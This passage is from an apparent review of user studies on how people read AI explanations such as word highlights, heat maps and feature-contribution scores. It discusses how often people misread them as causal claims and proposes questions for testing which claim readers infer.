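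People followed the highlights even when they were poor guides. LIME's top words attracted 67 percent of first substitutions, more than any other method's, but editing them lowered BERT's confidence less than editing the top words of Integrated Gradients or the student. Even when editing a word lowers confidence, the word may not be a but-for cause of the label. Deleting "profit" from the business headline reduces the lead of Business but doesn't change the label. A user who sees the classifier's confidence drop would be wrong to conclude that the label depended on the word, although the word did have influence.

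### How accurate a heat map has to be

In all these experiments, readers could go wrong either because they misread an explanation or because the explanation was wrong about the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only how accurate the explanation was. They used graphs of made-up measurements over time, so their results apply to highlighted text only by analogy.

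Each graph was a jagged line containing a peak if it belonged to class A, or a valley if it belonged to class B. Random fluctuations produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed the heat map to find the one that indicated the class. The heat map showed them where to look without explaining what to look for. Similarly, a reader who sees a highlighted word has to work out which property of the word mattered.

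The researchers divided 200 people into four groups. One group saw heat maps centred on the correct part of the line. For the other three, they shifted the coloured region sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered that part. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more and described the pattern they thought the AI used. The AI was imaginary, so the researchers knew its exact rule.

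| Coloured region on the right part (%) | Correct predictions (%) | People who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85 | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70 | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55 | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so people learned very little from heat maps that were 70 percent accurate or worse. The difference between heat maps that were 85 and 100 percent accurate was too uncertain to show whether a small error matters. The experiment had no group without heat maps, so it can't show whether the shifted ones misled people or just failed to help them.

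Even perfect heat maps helped only some people. In the group that saw them, 23 of 51 predicted at least 16 of the 20 classes correctly, while many others scored near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a different pattern, such as a general trend in the line, and two gave no pattern.

Jacovi and Goldberg had warned that people might predict a model's output without understanding how it decides, and these nine people may have done that. They may have learned to associate certain highlighted shapes with a class while believing that something else drove the decision. Some may instead have understood the rule but found it hard to put into words, and a short written answer can't show which is true.

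People's sense of understanding was also unreliable. In the groups with the two least accurate kinds of heat map, 40 and 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent of those with perfect heat maps. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction success only when the heat maps were fully correct.

### Filling gaps with assumptions

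Interviews can reveal beliefs that a prediction score doesn't show. The interviews in *Explanation Navigator* come closest to asking people directly what an explanation means to them, although they used tables of credit data, not text. The nine participants, who had no training in machine learning, studied an AI's decision about Alex, who had applied for a higher credit-card limit and received a score of 31. They explained their reasoning after each answer.

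Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time. Each explanation could answer some of the researchers' questions but not others. When an explanation lacked the information needed, participants seldom said so and usually relied on assumptions.

| Explanation | What people wrongly inferred from it | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| How much each fact raised or lowered the score | What would happen if the fact changed | 4 of 9 |
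| The smallest set of changes that would give a better score | Which facts had mattered most for the original score | 7 of 9 |
| Curves of the score as one fact varies | Which facts had mattered most for the original score | 9 of 9 |

One participant saw that three facts had lowered Alex's score and concluded, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". But a value can also lower a score by being too high. If an AI gives the best scores to people with about three loans, an applicant with six would see that the number of loans had lowered their score, but taking out a seventh would lower it further.

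Participants also reasoned in the opposite direction, from what would change the score to what had produced it. But a fact that had lowered the score a lot may be missing from the smallest set of changes because other facts are easier to change. In both directions, participants confused how much a fact contributed to a decision with what changing it would do. A reader makes the same mistake by taking a high score for "profit" to mean that the label would change without that word.

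These assumptions were hard to correct. Even when participants saw all three explanations together, which was enough to answer every question, many kept relying on the one they found most intuitive. One participant had ranked the facts by their curves and took the contribution scores as confirmation because the two happened to agree. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying the right explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people that their earlier reasoning was wrong.

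The researchers then tested 316 people online with questions that included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". Some saw the contribution scores and others saw the curves. For each type of explanation, one group received only a short note on what it showed. When "cannot tell" was the right answer, the group with contribution scores and the note chose it 28.7 percent of the time, and the group with curves and the note chose it 16.4 percent of the time. Both groups did much better on questions that the explanation could answer, and the contribution-score group got 67.6 percent of those right.

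Most people who saw a general note about what the explanation showed remained unaware of what it didn't show. Other groups talked to a chatbot that told them when a question went beyond the explanation, and why. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised unanswerable questions 49.7 percent of the time for contribution scores and 34.3 percent for curves. When the chatbot had also supplied the explanation that did answer their question, the figures were 65.7 and 60.6 percent. These results are relevant to whether a caption could prevent people from misreading a highlight.

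Some of that improvement may have come from the extra time these groups spent, about 16 minutes compared with 10. People could also have learned from the chatbot that "cannot tell" was often the right answer. But they didn't choose it for every question, because with the full chatbot they also got 80.4 percent of the answerable questions about contribution scores right. So people can learn which questions they can't answer from an explanation, but they seem to need a correction aimed at their specific mistake.

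### Causal claims in published research

People with technical training make similar mistakes. *Explanation Navigator* cites one study that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists, and another that found practitioners' expectations of importance scores did not always match how the methods worked.

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that, according to their survey, have appeared in published papers that apply scoring methods:

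- a feature caused the prediction,
- raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score,
- one feature is more important than another for the real-world phenomenon under study.

They don't name the papers or count them, so the list shows which errors to look for but not how common they are.

One of their own examples, which they use for a different purpose, shows what can go wrong with the claim about raising a feature by one unit. A model with a single input x computes 1 − exp(−5x). At x = 1, with 0 as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of about 0.993. But raising x from 1 to 2 changes the output by only

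$$(1-e^{-10})-(1-e^{-5})\approx0.007$$

The score correctly describes the whole change from 0 to 1, but it is a very poor predictor of the next unit's effect because the output has almost reached its maximum.

Sarpong and Commey argue that none of the three statements follows from a standard scoring method without strong assumptions about the process that produced the data. Their argument is convincing for the claim about the real world. If a classifier treats "My family" as a sign of a fake review, that doesn't show why people write fake reviews, or that mentioning one's family makes a review fake.

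For claims about the model itself, their objection seems too strict. Anyone who can run the news classifier can delete "profit" from the headline and see whether the label changes. This is a valid causal test of the model, whatever produced the headlines in the training data. The error is treating a score as the result of such a test when it isn't one.

Some experts do distinguish between knowing which features mattered and knowing why the model made a prediction. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) showed three specialists a display that combined heat maps with decision rules for a classifier of weather data. All three agreed that they could identify which features were driving the prediction, but only one agreed that "I understand why the model made this prediction". The other two were unsure. Three people are too few to show how common such caution is, and the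 study used data from tables, not text.

### Finding the sentence that made a difference

Levy and colleagues asked people a precise causal question about the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which they showed without highlights. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the meaning of a later sentence if it were removed. They did barely better than guessing, and borderline cases are unlikely to explain this result. Another language model rated the similarity of the original and new versions of the later sentence from 0 to 10. The researchers counted an earlier sentence as influential only if the rating was 2 or lower, and as not influential only if it was 8 or higher. They also chose the three wrong options at random from the sentences without influence, instead of looking for tempting ones. The problems were easy enough for educated adults to follow,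 and the most accurate participants earned a bonus.

A stronger objection is that the test measures only how deleting a remark changes what the model writes next. In the problem about 60-metre sprints, deleting the remark about breaking the problem down made the model begin a sentence about what it should find first, but it might have stated the length of a sprint one sentence later. The result therefore doesn't show that the model got the length from the remark or needed the remark to solve the problem.

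Highlights are similarly ambiguous. A highlight can mark the source of a piece of information or a word without which the output would have changed, and readers may not notice which of these they have in mind.

### Asking readers which claim they infer

None of these studies asked readers directly whether they take a highlight to mean that the marked words caused a decision, favoured it over an alternative, or were enough to produce it. Participants in Schuff and colleagues' experiments rated only how important a word seemed, and Yin and Neubig's participants predicted a model's next word. Arora and colleagues come closest to asking this for highlighted text, because their participants acted on the marked words, but the task required them to treat those words as something to change.

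The questions from *Explanation Navigator* would be easy to adapt. A researcher could show people the business headline with "profit" highlighted, tell them that the classifier chose Business, and ask:

1. Would the label change if the word "profit" were missing?
2. Would the label stay the same if "profit" were the only visible word?
3. Did "profit" favour Business over Sci/Tech?

Each question would allow the answers "yes", "no" and "cannot tell from this highlight". For the toy classifier, the true answers are no, yes and yes, but a bare highlight doesn't establish any of them. People who choose "yes" or "no" have therefore added a causal claim, and researchers can tell which one from the question.
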